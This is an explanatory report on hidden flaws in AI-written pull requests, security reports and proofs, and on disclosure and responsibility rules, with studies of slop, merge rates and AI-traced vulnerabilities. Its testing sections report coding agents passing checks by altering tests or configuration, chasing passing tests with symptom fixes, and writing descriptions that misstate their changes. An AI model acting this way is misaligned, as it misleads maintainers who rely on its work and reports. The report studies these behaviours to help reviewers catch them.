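# AI-generated contributions with hidden flaws: disclosure, responsibility and good faith in open source, bug bounties and mathematics

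## What is a hidden flaw in an AI-generated contribution, and why does disclosure matter?

Open-source software, bug bounty programs and mathematical research all depend on people who check work sent by others, often strangers. These checkers are few, and many are volunteers. AI systems can now write a code change, a security report or a proof quickly. Much of this work is good, but some contains errors that the sender and a quick reader both miss. Projects and mathematicians have responded by asking senders to disclose their use of AI and to take responsibility for the result. How much either demand helps depends on the kind of error and why the sender missed it.

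### Who sends, who checks, who loses

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. The submitter is whoever sends it under their own name, regardless of who or what wrote it. A maintainer reviews the request and has the authority to merge it into the project or reject it. Merging a bad change hurts the software's users and the maintainer, who has to look after the code long after the submitter has gone. In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), GitHub's Ashley Wolf calls this an imbalance of benefit, because the contributor may get the credit while the maintainer is left with the upkeep.

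A vulnerability report is a claim that some software has a security hole. The submitter sends it to the project, sometimes through a bug bounty program, which pays for valid reports. The maintainers or a security team then triage it, which means deciding whether the fault is real, whether it is a security matter and how serious it is. A false report can waste hours of the team's time, which is why, by GitHub's account, the curl project ended its bounty. If a submitter describes a real hole badly, the team may reject the report and leave users exposed.

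The author submits a mathematical manuscript, a referee advises and a journal editor decides. An undetected error harms the mathematicians who build on the result. Outsiders tend to overestimate how much checking happens. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, cites the mathematician Nathanson's view that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Fukui also recounts how Voevodsky, a celebrated mathematician, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. Nobody had checked it, because mathematicians don't check a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

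The formal rules don't fully settle who should have caught a hidden flaw. The American Mathematical Society places primary responsibility for correctness on the author, as Fukui notes, but a passage of its guidelines reproduced in the journal TUGboat also tells editors to accept a paper only if they are "reasonably certain" it is correct. Under the International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Journals*, referees have duties first to the editors, then to the mathematical public, and only then to the author, so an author who uses them as free proofreaders reverses that order.

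### Flaws that survive a first look

A hidden flaw is an error that survives a quick inspection and that the submitter did not know of or did not mention. Most of what maintainers complain about does not survive a quick inspection. They call it "AI slop". In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers et al. (2026) decline to define slop exactly, but list its typical features as superficial competence with little substance, far less effort than the output would once have required, and ease of mass production.

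*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examines what maintainers call slop. The researchers searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, found 1,786 of them in 76 repositories, and read the reasons given. Some problems were easy to see, such as code that did not build (42 cases) or a signature or stray message left by an AI tool (7 cases). Others took knowledge of the project to recognise, such as a fix that did not solve the underlying problem (64 cases). Maintainers said only that the work looked AI-made in 117 cases and gave no reason in 439. Slop is therefore a reviewer's judgement, and the researchers warn that the label may include poor work by human beginners.

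The same data cannot show how common hidden flaws are. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 requests, and a change whose flaw the reviewer missed would never have received the label.

Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or treats a symptom without fixing the cause. He helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a database query engine. Several contributors had sent it patches that each extended the query planner to handle one more kind of query, and each patch introduced new bugs that produced wrong results. Such a patch can look fine when reviewed on its own. Lamb adds that human-written pull requests often have the same faults, so AI mostly changes how many arrive and how well they read.

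Fukui's own manuscript is the mathematical counterpart. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different positive square numbers. A journal's reviewer predicted that the proof contained a mistake but declined to look for it, and advised him to write the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. Fukui did so over several months, with AI coding agents doing most of the typing. In the last step, he had to state as a separate claim an assumption that the manuscript had never stated and that he had not noticed. The whole argument depended on it, and he had no proof of it.

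### How much of it did the AI write?

AI-assisted work is written by a human with help from AI, while AI-generated work is mostly or wholly produced by AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions and found that projects draw this line in different places. The kornia project counts autocompletion, refactoring and drafts as assistance, and reserves "AI-generated" for cases where an agent produced most of the code or the request. Its maintainers admit that the boundary is fuzzy and promise not to punish anyone over it. The picoclaw project uses "fully AI-generated" for code that AI wrote and the contributor then reviewed and validated. Under that definition, a fully generated change may have been checked more carefully than a lightly assisted one, so a label for how much the AI wrote doesn't show how well anyone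 checked the work.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when a tool, rather than a person who signed for the patch, created a "meaningful amount" of the patch's content. They exempt spelling fixes, identifier completion and automatic reformatting, but cover a single function written by a chatbot or a change description that the contributor used a tool to translate from another language.

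Autonomous agents, at the far end, are AI systems that open pull requests or send reports without a person approving each one. The maintainer may be the first person to read such a contribution.

### Recording the tool and assigning the fault

People use "attribution" to mean both recording what a tool did and deciding who is to blame if the result is wrong. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, in its version for kernel 7.0, puts these under separate headings. Contributors record the tool's name and model version in an "Assisted-by" line, a provenance tag in the commit message, which is the note that accompanies each change. Responsibility goes with the sign-off, a separate line that AI agents may not add. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

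The sign-off is older than AI coding tools and began with a narrower purpose. In the early 2000s the SCO Group, a software company, alleged in litigation that the Linux kernel contained its code without permission. Kernel maintainers responded with the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that a developer certifies by adding "Signed-off-by" with a name and email address. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* gives the full text. The developer certifies that at least one of these is true:

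- they created the contribution "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- it builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence allowing them to submit it;
- someone else who made the same certification gave it to them, and they have not modified it.

They also agree that the record stays public indefinitely. The certificate is a one-way statement, neither a contract nor a licence.

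The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works. A developer can truthfully sign it for a broken patch, so the duty to review AI output adds to what the certificate requires. The words "in part" are also harder to apply than they were in 2004, because someone must now decide how much a person has to add to a model's output for those words to be true.

A project can hold contributors responsible for AI-generated work without keeping a record that AI was used. Hora and colleagues quote the policy of Requests, a Python library, whose maintainers let contributors use language models but insist that they remove any tag naming the model as co-author and take "full ownership of every line". Mathematicians have tended to ask for both disclosure and responsibility. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a paper on AI-guided proofs, calls for accurate disclosure of the AI's role while leaving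 responsibility with people who can explain, defend and correct the result. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, also combines disclosure with human responsibility for correctness, according to the Lorentz Center, the Dutch workshop venue where it originated.

### Why the submitter missed it

When a maintainer finds a serious error in a change that looked sound, the submitter may have made reasonable checks and still been wrong, as Fukui was. They may have carelessly sent whatever the tool produced. They may have wanted a bounty, a published credit or a line on a résumé, and cared little whether the work was right. Or they may have put the flaw there on purpose.

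These explanations overlap, since a person chasing a bounty is often careless as well, but they call for different responses. Someone who checked properly needs to hear what went wrong, and perhaps the project needs a better test. Harsh treatment can discourage such a person from contributing again. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which about 30% of surveyed contributors whose pull requests had failed said the experience demotivated them or discouraged further contributions. Correcting a careless submitter's error achieves little, because the next submission will have another, so it makes more sense to demand evidence of checking before reading further. People who submit for a reward respond to changes in the reward. After sabotage, the project needs to recheck everything else that account has sent, as well as repair the patch.

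Sabotage seems to be the rarest of these, or at least the one maintainers least often suspect. Raskin and colleagues found 3 pull requests in their collection that a maintainer flagged as possibly malicious, for reasons such as suspicious dependencies. They found 13 that maintainers closed because the submitter was using the project for private ends, such as advertising a service or trying out an AI tool. Signs of carelessness are easier to find. Lamb reports that one account opened 12 DataFusion pull requests in under three hours, and he doubts that anyone paid much attention to them.

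Even so, Lamb thinks most of the people involved mean well, and GitHub takes the same view of contributors generally. Nobody has measured motives directly, but these impressions come from people who see a great many submissions. They support a presumption of good faith, which means treating a flawed submission as an honest mistake until there is evidence otherwise. That presumption used to be easier to hold because the submission itself gave some evidence of the contributor's motives.

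### Effort as evidence

Rahman and colleagues describe code review as resting on an implicit contract in which contributors make their changes reviewable and reviewers give scarce attention in return. Lamb felt he owed a proper review to anyone who had learned the DataFusion code, the Rust programming language and the project's procedures well enough to open a pull request, because doing so showed commitment. A forum post about Vouch, a contributor-vetting tool, quotes its developer, Mitchell Hashimoto, as saying that for more than 20 years the work of understanding a codebase filtered out many poor contributions.

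The effort behind a contribution used to show that somebody had thought about the change and would probably be around to answer questions. It never proved the work correct, since a person can spend a month on a patch and get it wrong. The need for effort was also an unfair filter, as GitHub concedes, because it kept out people who might have contributed well.

AI removes most of the effort of writing a contribution but none of the effort of reviewing it, as the maintainers of the Godot game engine report in *Contribution policy 2026* (2026). Research on job applications gives some idea of how this affects writing as evidence of effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) compared written applications on an online labour platform before and after language models arrived. Before, applicants who put in more effort sent stronger written signals. Among applications written with the platform's AI tool,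 more effort went with weaker signals, although the average signal was higher at every level of effort than it had been before. The parallel with code is loose, because more than three quarters of the earlier applications had taken under two minutes, far less than it takes to learn a large codebase.

*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) presents a theoretical model of academic journals whose reviewers are partly swayed by polish, meaning presentation beyond what communicates the research. This weakness does little harm while polish is hard to produce. Once polish becomes easy enough to produce, the journal can go from beneficial to harmful even though the reviewers behave just as before. For some parameter values, however, the journal stays beneficial no matter how easy or hard polish is to produce. If polish becomes almost effortless, it also stops crowding out substance, and the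 remaining harm is waste. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that review works as well as it used to just because reviewers are as careful as ever.

Reviewers appear to be adjusting. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 people with code-review experience about changes that had passed automated tests. For a refactor, which reorganises code without being meant to change its behaviour, 52.3% said they would probably accept a human-written revision without further explanation, compared with 19.7% for an AI-generated one. This was the widest gap among the eight types of change in the survey. Flaws can easily go unnoticed in a refactor, because tests may not reveal every change in behaviour. The gap overstates the effect of AI authorship alone, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about human explanation. The reviewers wanted to see validation and a person who understood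 the change and would take responsibility for it, but they did not reject AI work as such.

### What disclosure could do, and the case against it

If the effort behind a contribution no longer shows how it was made, the obvious remedy is to ask the submitter. Disclosure is a submitter's statement that AI was used, sometimes including which tool and for what. It could help in three ways.

The most immediate purpose of disclosure is to direct scrutiny. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, wanted only a "signal" that someone had used a language model, so that he could review the patch accordingly. Stoakes (2026), who quotes him in a July mailing-list reply, agreed and also wanted contributors to indicate, even vaguely, how much of the patch the model had written. Disclosure also records provenance. Hora and colleagues note that this matters legally because a model sometimes reproduces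 its training data almost word for word, and a record helps a project vet contributions for that risk later. A record could also support audits. If a tool turned out to make a characteristic mistake, maintainers could search the project's history for changes made with it, but only if the tag named the tool, and Stoakes was happy to leave out the model's name.

The objections are of uneven weight:

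- Jeff Layton, in a message that Pinchart (2026) quotes, argued that contributors follow the kernel's tagging rule unevenly, which makes the data unreliable.
- He also complained that the tags give AI companies free advertising.
- His third point was that nobody had made clear what the information was for.
- When Gilbert (2025) proposed a disclosure tag for the kernel, Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that developers had never had to label content from other automatic tools.
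- *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* (2025), a blog post, holds that AI use does not matter once the submitter has read every line and vouches for it.
- AI users may find it unfair to face demands that other authors escape, an objection that *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) answers, for mathematics, by arguing that they have done less work and should carry a higher burden of proof.

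Leaving out the product name would answer the complaint about advertising. Vouching for every line doesn't settle the matter, because a careless submitter can make the same promise and reviewers can't tell who has really checked the work. Uneven compliance is the harder problem, because the people most likely to disclose are presumably the conscientious ones, whose work needs the warning least. Kroah-Hartman answered that he can ask a contributor he suspects, and if they lie, "that's on them". A lie would certainly count against the presumption of good faith, but failing to disclose is weaker evidence. Corbet (2026), who looks after the kernel's documentation, replied in the same discussion that ignorance of the rules is one of the biggest reasons people fail to follow them.

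## How do flaws in AI-written code get past the submitter and the reviewer?

Disclosure may prompt a reviewer to check a patch more carefully, but the reviewer still has to know where to look. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) collected mistakes that developers had blamed on AI tools. Their sources were 230 commits that fixed such mistakes, ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub, and interviews with 20 people who code with AI. About a quarter of the mistakes were errors in syntax, names or file paths, which a compiler or a first run usually exposes. Mistakes in code that runs are harder to catch, and 19 of the 20 interviewees said that AI tools write valid code with subtle bugs that are difficult to spot by reading.

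### A patch that passes its tests and is wrong

This example is invented. A program loads records from a database a page at a time, and users complain that some records appear twice. A contributor asks an AI agent to fix the problem and submits the result:

```diff
 def load_all(fetch, total, size):
     rows = []
     for page in range(ceil(total / size)):
         rows += fetch(start=page * (size - 1), count=size)
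-    return rows
+    return list(dict.fromkeys(rows))  # remove duplicates

+def test_no_duplicates():
+    rows = load_all(fetch_letters, total=6, size=3)
+    assert len(rows) == len(set(rows))
```

Suppose the records are the letters A to F, in pages of three. The old code loaded ABC and then CDE, so C appeared twice and F was missing. The second page started one record too early because the line that calls `fetch` multiplies by `size - 1` instead of `size`. The patch removes the duplicate, which was the only visible sign of this mistake, but doesn't correct the line. The new code returns ABCDE, which passes the test because it has no duplicates, but F is still missing.

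The contributor's test is genuine, since it fails on the old code and passes on the new. A reviewer who read only the changed lines would find nothing wrong with them. Comparing the output with the full list, ABCDEF, or asking why the duplicates appeared would have caught the error.

### Where the flaws hide, and which checks find them

The invented patch treats a symptom, and Tufano and colleagues found real conversations in which the model did the same. One developer wanted a program to restore stress marks, the symbols that show which syllable of a word to stress. The generated code treated each mark as punctuation and split it from its word, and no later step could put it back correctly. The model kept patching the spacing and the word matching but never changed the splitting. De Icaza, who maintains a terminal emulator library, writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI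 Contributions* (2026) that coding agents still tend to take the shortest path to a passing test. To catch a symptom fix, a reviewer can ask the submitter what caused the fault and then try inputs the submitter didn't consider.

Sometimes the new tests don't run the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined merged pull requests in which agents had changed both code and tests. The agents' tests ran changed lines that the existing tests had missed in only 35.9% of the Java requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In Java this was partly because the existing tests often covered every changed line already. In Python the agents tended to add tests that ran other code. A test can also bypass the code it is supposed to check if it relies on too many mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as databases. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*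 (2026) reports that agents added mocks in 36% of their test commits, compared with 26% for other authors.

A coverage report for the changed lines would expose the first problem. Running the new test against the old code, where it ought to fail, would expose many cases of both. But human contributors may do no better. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared agent-supported and human-authored requests among 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. In the 95 repositories they could build, they detected no difference in how well tests covered the changed production code. They also cite a benchmark in which agents did worst on old tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour, because the agents were reacting to test failures.

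An agent can also pass a check by changing it, whether by skipping the failing test, loosening the expected value or editing the build configuration. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often this happens in open-source projects. Tufano and colleagues recorded only seven errors in the configuration of automated checks, and these weren't necessarily attempts to force a pass. Agents don't seem especially prone to deleting tests. For changes of the same size, Milanese and colleagues put the odds that an agent-supported request deleted tests at 0.51 to 0.77 times those for a human-authored one. However, they studied merged requests, and maintainers may have rejected the worst cases. Projects can guard against altered checks by running their own copy of the tests and configuration against the patch, and having a person approve any change to those files.

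A dropped detail is harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen to notice. In one of the shared conversations, a developer asked for and got a method that filled in default values, then asked the model to extend the program to more data types. The model did so but left out the method, which the developer noticed. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees confirmed that AI tools leave out features they have asked for. It is easier to miss a detail that never affected the output, such as the performance annotation that an AI-written Linux kernel patch dropped in 2025. Ordinary tests don't help much, since a slower program still gives the right answers. A benchmark might catch the omission, and so might a reviewer who reads the deleted lines as carefully as the added ones and asks whether the author meant to remove each of them.

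Finally, a change can be correct but solve the wrong problem, a complaint Lamb made about patches to DataFusion. Tufano and colleagues traced 43 mistakes to incomplete instructions from the user. A model fills the gaps in a vague request with guesses, and tests based on the same guesses will pass. Automated checks are unlikely to catch this, but the submitter can agree on the problem with a maintainer before writing any code, or the person who reported the fault can try the patch.

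### Why polish misleads reviewers

A long, confident description used to be a weak sign of care, because it was hard to write convincingly about code you didn't understand. A language model can write one whether or not the code works. In one conversation that Tufano and colleagues describe, the model kept using functions that didn't exist, explained each attempt with the same confidence, and after a few rounds returned to its original mistake. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research which found that agents' descriptions occasionally misstate what their own changes do. A reviewer who reads such a description first may look for what it describes and miss what the code actually does.

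Comments have also lost much of their value as a sign of care. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents and from people between December 2024 and July 2025. The median changes from Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor added comment lines, while the median human change added none. Claude Code commented most heavily, but 9.5% of its analysed requests contained a pattern associated with security holes, about twice the human rate. Size may account for much of that difference, since its median request changed 495 lines, against 52 for people.

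Length makes a patch look thorough and also makes its flaws harder to find. Lamb describes a change whose first version ran to more than 1,200 lines. The merged version had 191 and made the new behaviour easy to see. In another case, he repeatedly asked the author to read the patch's "wall-of-text" comments and rewrite them in their own words, and the patch shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

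Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Lamb has noticed maintainers approving requests seemingly because a coding agent had approved them. AI review can still be useful. De Icaza runs two AI reviewers on each contribution before he reads it closely and makes the decision himself. He says they find design faults that would take him hours to trace.

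### What maintainers merge, and what they would merge

Merge rates are the easiest figures to collect. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in popular repositories, of which 6,774 (61%) had been merged. Kraishan's counts, from a wider set of repositories, give merge rates of 71% for agents and 76% for people. Rates for individual agents range from 43% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a better-controlled comparison, which held the author and the project constant and found that people's Claude Code requests were merged less often than the ones they wrote themselves.

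Whether a pull request is merged is weak evidence of whether it has hidden flaws. A merged request may contain a flaw that the maintainer missed, and maintainers sometimes reject sound work because someone else has already fixed the problem or the submitter has stopped responding. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that only 35.7% of the rejections they examined reflected a clear failure by the agent. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) studied 40,214 requests in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* and found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of merging, for both people and agents.

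METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers were not told which patches were AI-written. The AI patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects.

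The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR used that figure as its baseline. Even with this adjustment, it estimates that maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some refusals were over style or project conventions, which users of the software wouldn't notice. Others were over hidden flaws, where the patch broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem.

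The result is good evidence that passing tests is a poor substitute for review, but weaker evidence about how agents compare with people. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. The maintainers also couldn't run their usual automated checks, and the models are more than a year old. OpenAI has pointed out that tests written for one particular fix may also reject other valid ones, but METR looked for this and found it in only one of 27 issues.

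### Published vulnerabilities

Some flaws pass review, get released and end up in public security advisories. *Vibe Security Radar*, a tracker run by Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab, lists 78 vulnerabilities from May 2025 to 24 March 2026 that it traces to AI-written code. It classes 43 of them as high or critical. One was in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Its plugin for a chat service could restrict access to a list of approved users, but if the list was empty, the plugin let people through when it should have kept everyone out.

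Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes how the lab's researchers trace a vulnerability from the commit that fixed it back to the commit that introduced the faulty lines. They check that earlier commit for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line, and leave out code without one. They also use a language model to judge whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

The true number is therefore higher. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, estimates it at five to ten times what the tracker detects. He extrapolates from projects such as OpenClaw, which has more than 300 security advisories but has removed most traces of AI tools, so the team can confirm only about 20 cases. This makes his estimate plausible but rough. Claude Code appears most often in the tracker,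 mainly because it always leaves a signature, according to Zhao.

The tracker's monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. The number of AI-written commits was growing too, so this doesn't establish that the error rate rose. The search for vulnerabilities has also intensified since then, which could contribute to any later rise in the count. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) reports that disclosed vulnerabilities of all kinds passed 100,000 for the year in November, more than double the total for 2025, as AI systems found flaws faster than companies could fix them. Subtracting the AI cases from the total doesn't give a human rate either. Zhao warned in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that his team had found no sign of AI in the roughly 50,000 other cases, but that this didn't necessarily mean humans had written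 the code.

### Is human code any better?

People write code with hidden flaws too. The maintainers in METR's study turned down almost a third of the human patches, all of which their projects had previously accepted. Eight of the 20 people Tufano and colleagues interviewed thought many AI faults resemble human ones, though almost all had also seen bugs they considered specific to AI. Tufano and colleagues' catalogue doesn't show which kind of code is worse, because it contains no human code and no count of the AI-written code that was fine.

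Three studies compare AI-written code with human-written code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later fixes to merged pull requests, Kraishan looked for reverts and insecure patterns, and *SWE-chat* (2026) ran a security scanner on commits by developers who use coding agents.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged requests that needed a confirmed fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 3.68% | 2.34% |
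| Merged requests followed by a revert within 90 days (Kraishan) | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Requests containing an insecure pattern (Kraishan) | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| New security warnings per 1,000 committed lines (*SWE-chat*) | 0.47 ("vibe-coded"), 0.15 (shared with a person) | 0.12 |

The figures on confirmed fixes deserve the most weight. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 2,012 merged pull requests from agents and 4,063 from humans up to June 2025, and used human annotators and a language model to check that each later pull request repaired the earlier one. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. In absolute terms, the gap is about one extra fix for every 75 merges. The agent that wrote a faulty change also wrote the fix in about 70% of cases, so some of the gap may exist because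 projects with an agent on hand repair small faults that other projects would leave alone.

Kraishan's revert figures are less reliable. They count revert-style commits to the file that a pull request changed most, and some of those commits may have undone someone else's work. Most of the Codex pull requests also came from repositories that were not in the human comparison. Codex did best of the five agents by this measure, but its merges had the highest rate of confirmed fixes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data. It would be unwise to rank the tools on either result.

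The two studies reached opposite results on security, but they used different scanners and different units, and neither confirmed that the patterns it flagged were exploitable. A comparison within *SWE-chat* is more informative. Code that agents wrote mostly by themselves had about three times as many warnings per line as code that people and agents wrote together. But developers choose which tasks to hand over completely, and those tasks may differ in risk.

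*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), another study, of a company that had told its engineers to double their output, found no clear evidence that AI-labelled requests led to more repairs. Engineers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug-fix request in the week after an AI-labelled request than after their other requests that month, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a request for a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general. The researchers call this suggestive because they couldn't link each fix to the change that made it necessary.

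Together, the studies support a modestly higher rate of flaws in the agent-written code of early 2025 than in human code, but they don't support the idea that human code is reliably clean. None of them counts flaws that nobody has found yet. The human groups probably also include some AI-written code that carried no signature, which would make any difference harder to see. Hardly any comparisons exist for the models in use at the end of 2026. De Icaza's impression is that the AI-written fixes he receives have gone from "flat-out wrong or lazy band-aids" to roughly right over the past year.

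## How much review work do flawed AI contributions cause?

The number of contributions may matter more to maintainers than a modest difference in flaw rates. If AI doubled the number of pull requests without changing their quality, maintainers would have twice as many flaws to find. Researchers have counted pull requests and asked reviewers how their work has changed, but they didn't time the reviews, so any figure in hours is an estimate.

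### What maintainers label as slop

Raskin and colleagues found the 1,786 requests that maintainers had marked as slop by searching titles and labels for "slop", "AI junk" or a similar term, then removing 173 false matches by hand. Searching titles works because maintainers often rename a request they consider slop. The earliest request dates from July 2024. The monthly number stayed at five or fewer until September 2025, then climbed to 50 in October, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May. It was nearly as high in June and July, the last months in the data.

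Of the 10,000 repositories searched, 76 were affected, and half of those had fewer than five requests. Hugging Face's machine-learning library Transformers received 454 and Click, a Python library for command-line tools, received 291, together about 42% of the total. The requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which sent just one.

Flagged requests were typically small, with medians of one commit, two changed files and 33 added lines. The medians for commits and files match those in a 2014 study of ordinary pull requests, which Raskin and colleagues use as a baseline from before AI coding tools. A few very large requests raise the mean to 1,414 added lines.

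The median flagged request received one comment, and half of the rejected requests were closed within about six and a half hours of arriving. The maintainer may have spent only a few minutes of that time on the request. If each of the 342 requests from May 2026 took ten minutes to dismiss, which is a guess, they would have taken 57 hours in total, spread across at least 14 projects.

The true volume is probably much higher. The search missed bad requests that maintainers closed without a label or described in other words. Some requests also disappear, as seven did during the study. The growth is harder to judge, because the word "slop" was becoming popular over the same period, so maintainers were less likely to use it in 2024.

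Maintainers merged 11 of the flagged requests, or 0.6%, compared with almost 85% of requests in the 2014 baseline. This difference is weak evidence about AI contributions in general, because a maintainer who labels something slop has usually decided to reject it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 requests from AI agents.

### More requests, and a smaller share merged

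Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for changes in the overall flow of contributions. The title refers to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it can't respond. The researchers collected about 1.2 million pull requests sent to 294 popular repositories from 2023 to 2025, excluding those from accounts marked as bots.

They had no comparison group of projects untouched by AI, so they fitted a Bayesian structural time series model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024. They then used it to project the 2025 figures, assuming the earlier pattern had continued. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual figures and that projection.

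The 294 projects together received about 520 more pull requests a week than the model projected, an increase of 6.8%. The share that maintainers merged was 1.06% lower than projected, in relative terms. For people who had contributed to a repository only once, it was 18.18% lower, or roughly two in five instead of roughly half.

That large drop affected few requests, because one-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra requests a week. The rest came from people who had contributed to the same repository more than once, and their merge rate was just 3.45% below the projection. The average project received fewer than two extra requests a week, but the growth was very uneven. Kibana, a data-visualisation tool from the company Elastic, went from 364 requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

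Afroz and colleagues describe an emerging "ecosystem crisis", which seems too strong for these averages. Raskin and colleagues suggest that the problem may be less severe across open source than it looks to the maintainers dealing with it. However, the data stop in December 2025, before most of the flagged requests in Raskin and colleagues' collection arrived.

The model also can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed in 2025, such as GitHub's own growth. As a check, the researchers reran it as though the change had come in January 2024. They found no false effect on pull requests, which is reassuring, but they did find one on issues, the bug reports and feature requests that users file, so the study's results for issues deserve little weight.

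A Linux Foundation survey also found that large projects suffered most from AI slop and that their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*.

### What it takes to check one request

Reviewers say they have more pull requests to check and each one takes more checking. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. About a quarter described low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers as a major problem. The researchers recruited some participants from repositories where agents were already active, so these percentages may be higher than they would be among reviewers in general.

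In the same survey, reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61.1% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-authored requests than for human ones. When reviewing AI-authored requests, 55.2% relied on working through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human requests, and 43.9% would block approval while doubts remained, compared with 19.4%. They were also more likely to run the code locally or rewrite part of the logic to test it.

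Records of actual reviews show a smaller difference. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that when people reviewed code, conversations were 11.8% longer for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviews of human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the increase is about a fifth of a round, and AI agents wrote some of the additional replies. But the number of rounds doesn't include the time a reviewer spends reading and testing before writing anything.

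Some of the extra work comes from maintainers checking pull requests they would once have merged without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined repositories that receive pull requests from AI agents. The share that merged every agent request without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026, while the share for human requests held fairly steady.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News discussions. One team had 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. A reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", and another complained of having to understand the submitter's AI output and supply the next prompt. The posts can't show how many developers feel this way, because the researchers searched for the phrase "AI slop", which people who are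 happy with AI contributions have little reason to use.

### Review time per accepted change

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A submitter spends 5 minutes prompting an agent and opening a pull request. A maintainer needs 60 minutes to review a good request and merge it, and *f* minutes to discover that a flawed one isn't worth merging. If *p* is the share of requests worth merging, the maintainer rejects (1 − *p*)/*p* requests for each one accepted. The review time per accepted change, in minutes, is therefore:

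60 + *f* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

| Share worth merging | Obvious flaw (*f* = 2) | Moderately hidden flaw (*f* = 20) | Well-hidden flaw (*f* = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60.5 minutes | 65 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 50% | 62 minutes | 80 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 10% | 78 minutes | 240 minutes | 600 minutes |

Real estimates of the share cover most of this range. The 71.5% merge rate for agents' requests is near the top. Near the bottom, Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* reports an estimate by Xavier Portilla Edo, from the Genkit project's core team, that one AI-generated request in ten is legitimate. Neither figure directly measures the share worth merging.

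Rejecting obvious slop adds only 18 minutes of work per accepted change, even when nine requests in ten are bad. If finding the flaws takes as long as a full review, the maintainer spends ten hours per accepted change, while the submitters spend 50 minutes producing all ten requests. Most of the review work therefore probably comes from flawed requests that look good enough to deserve a full review, rather than from slop that maintainers close within hours. The formula also leaves out the later work of repairing flaws that the maintainer misses.

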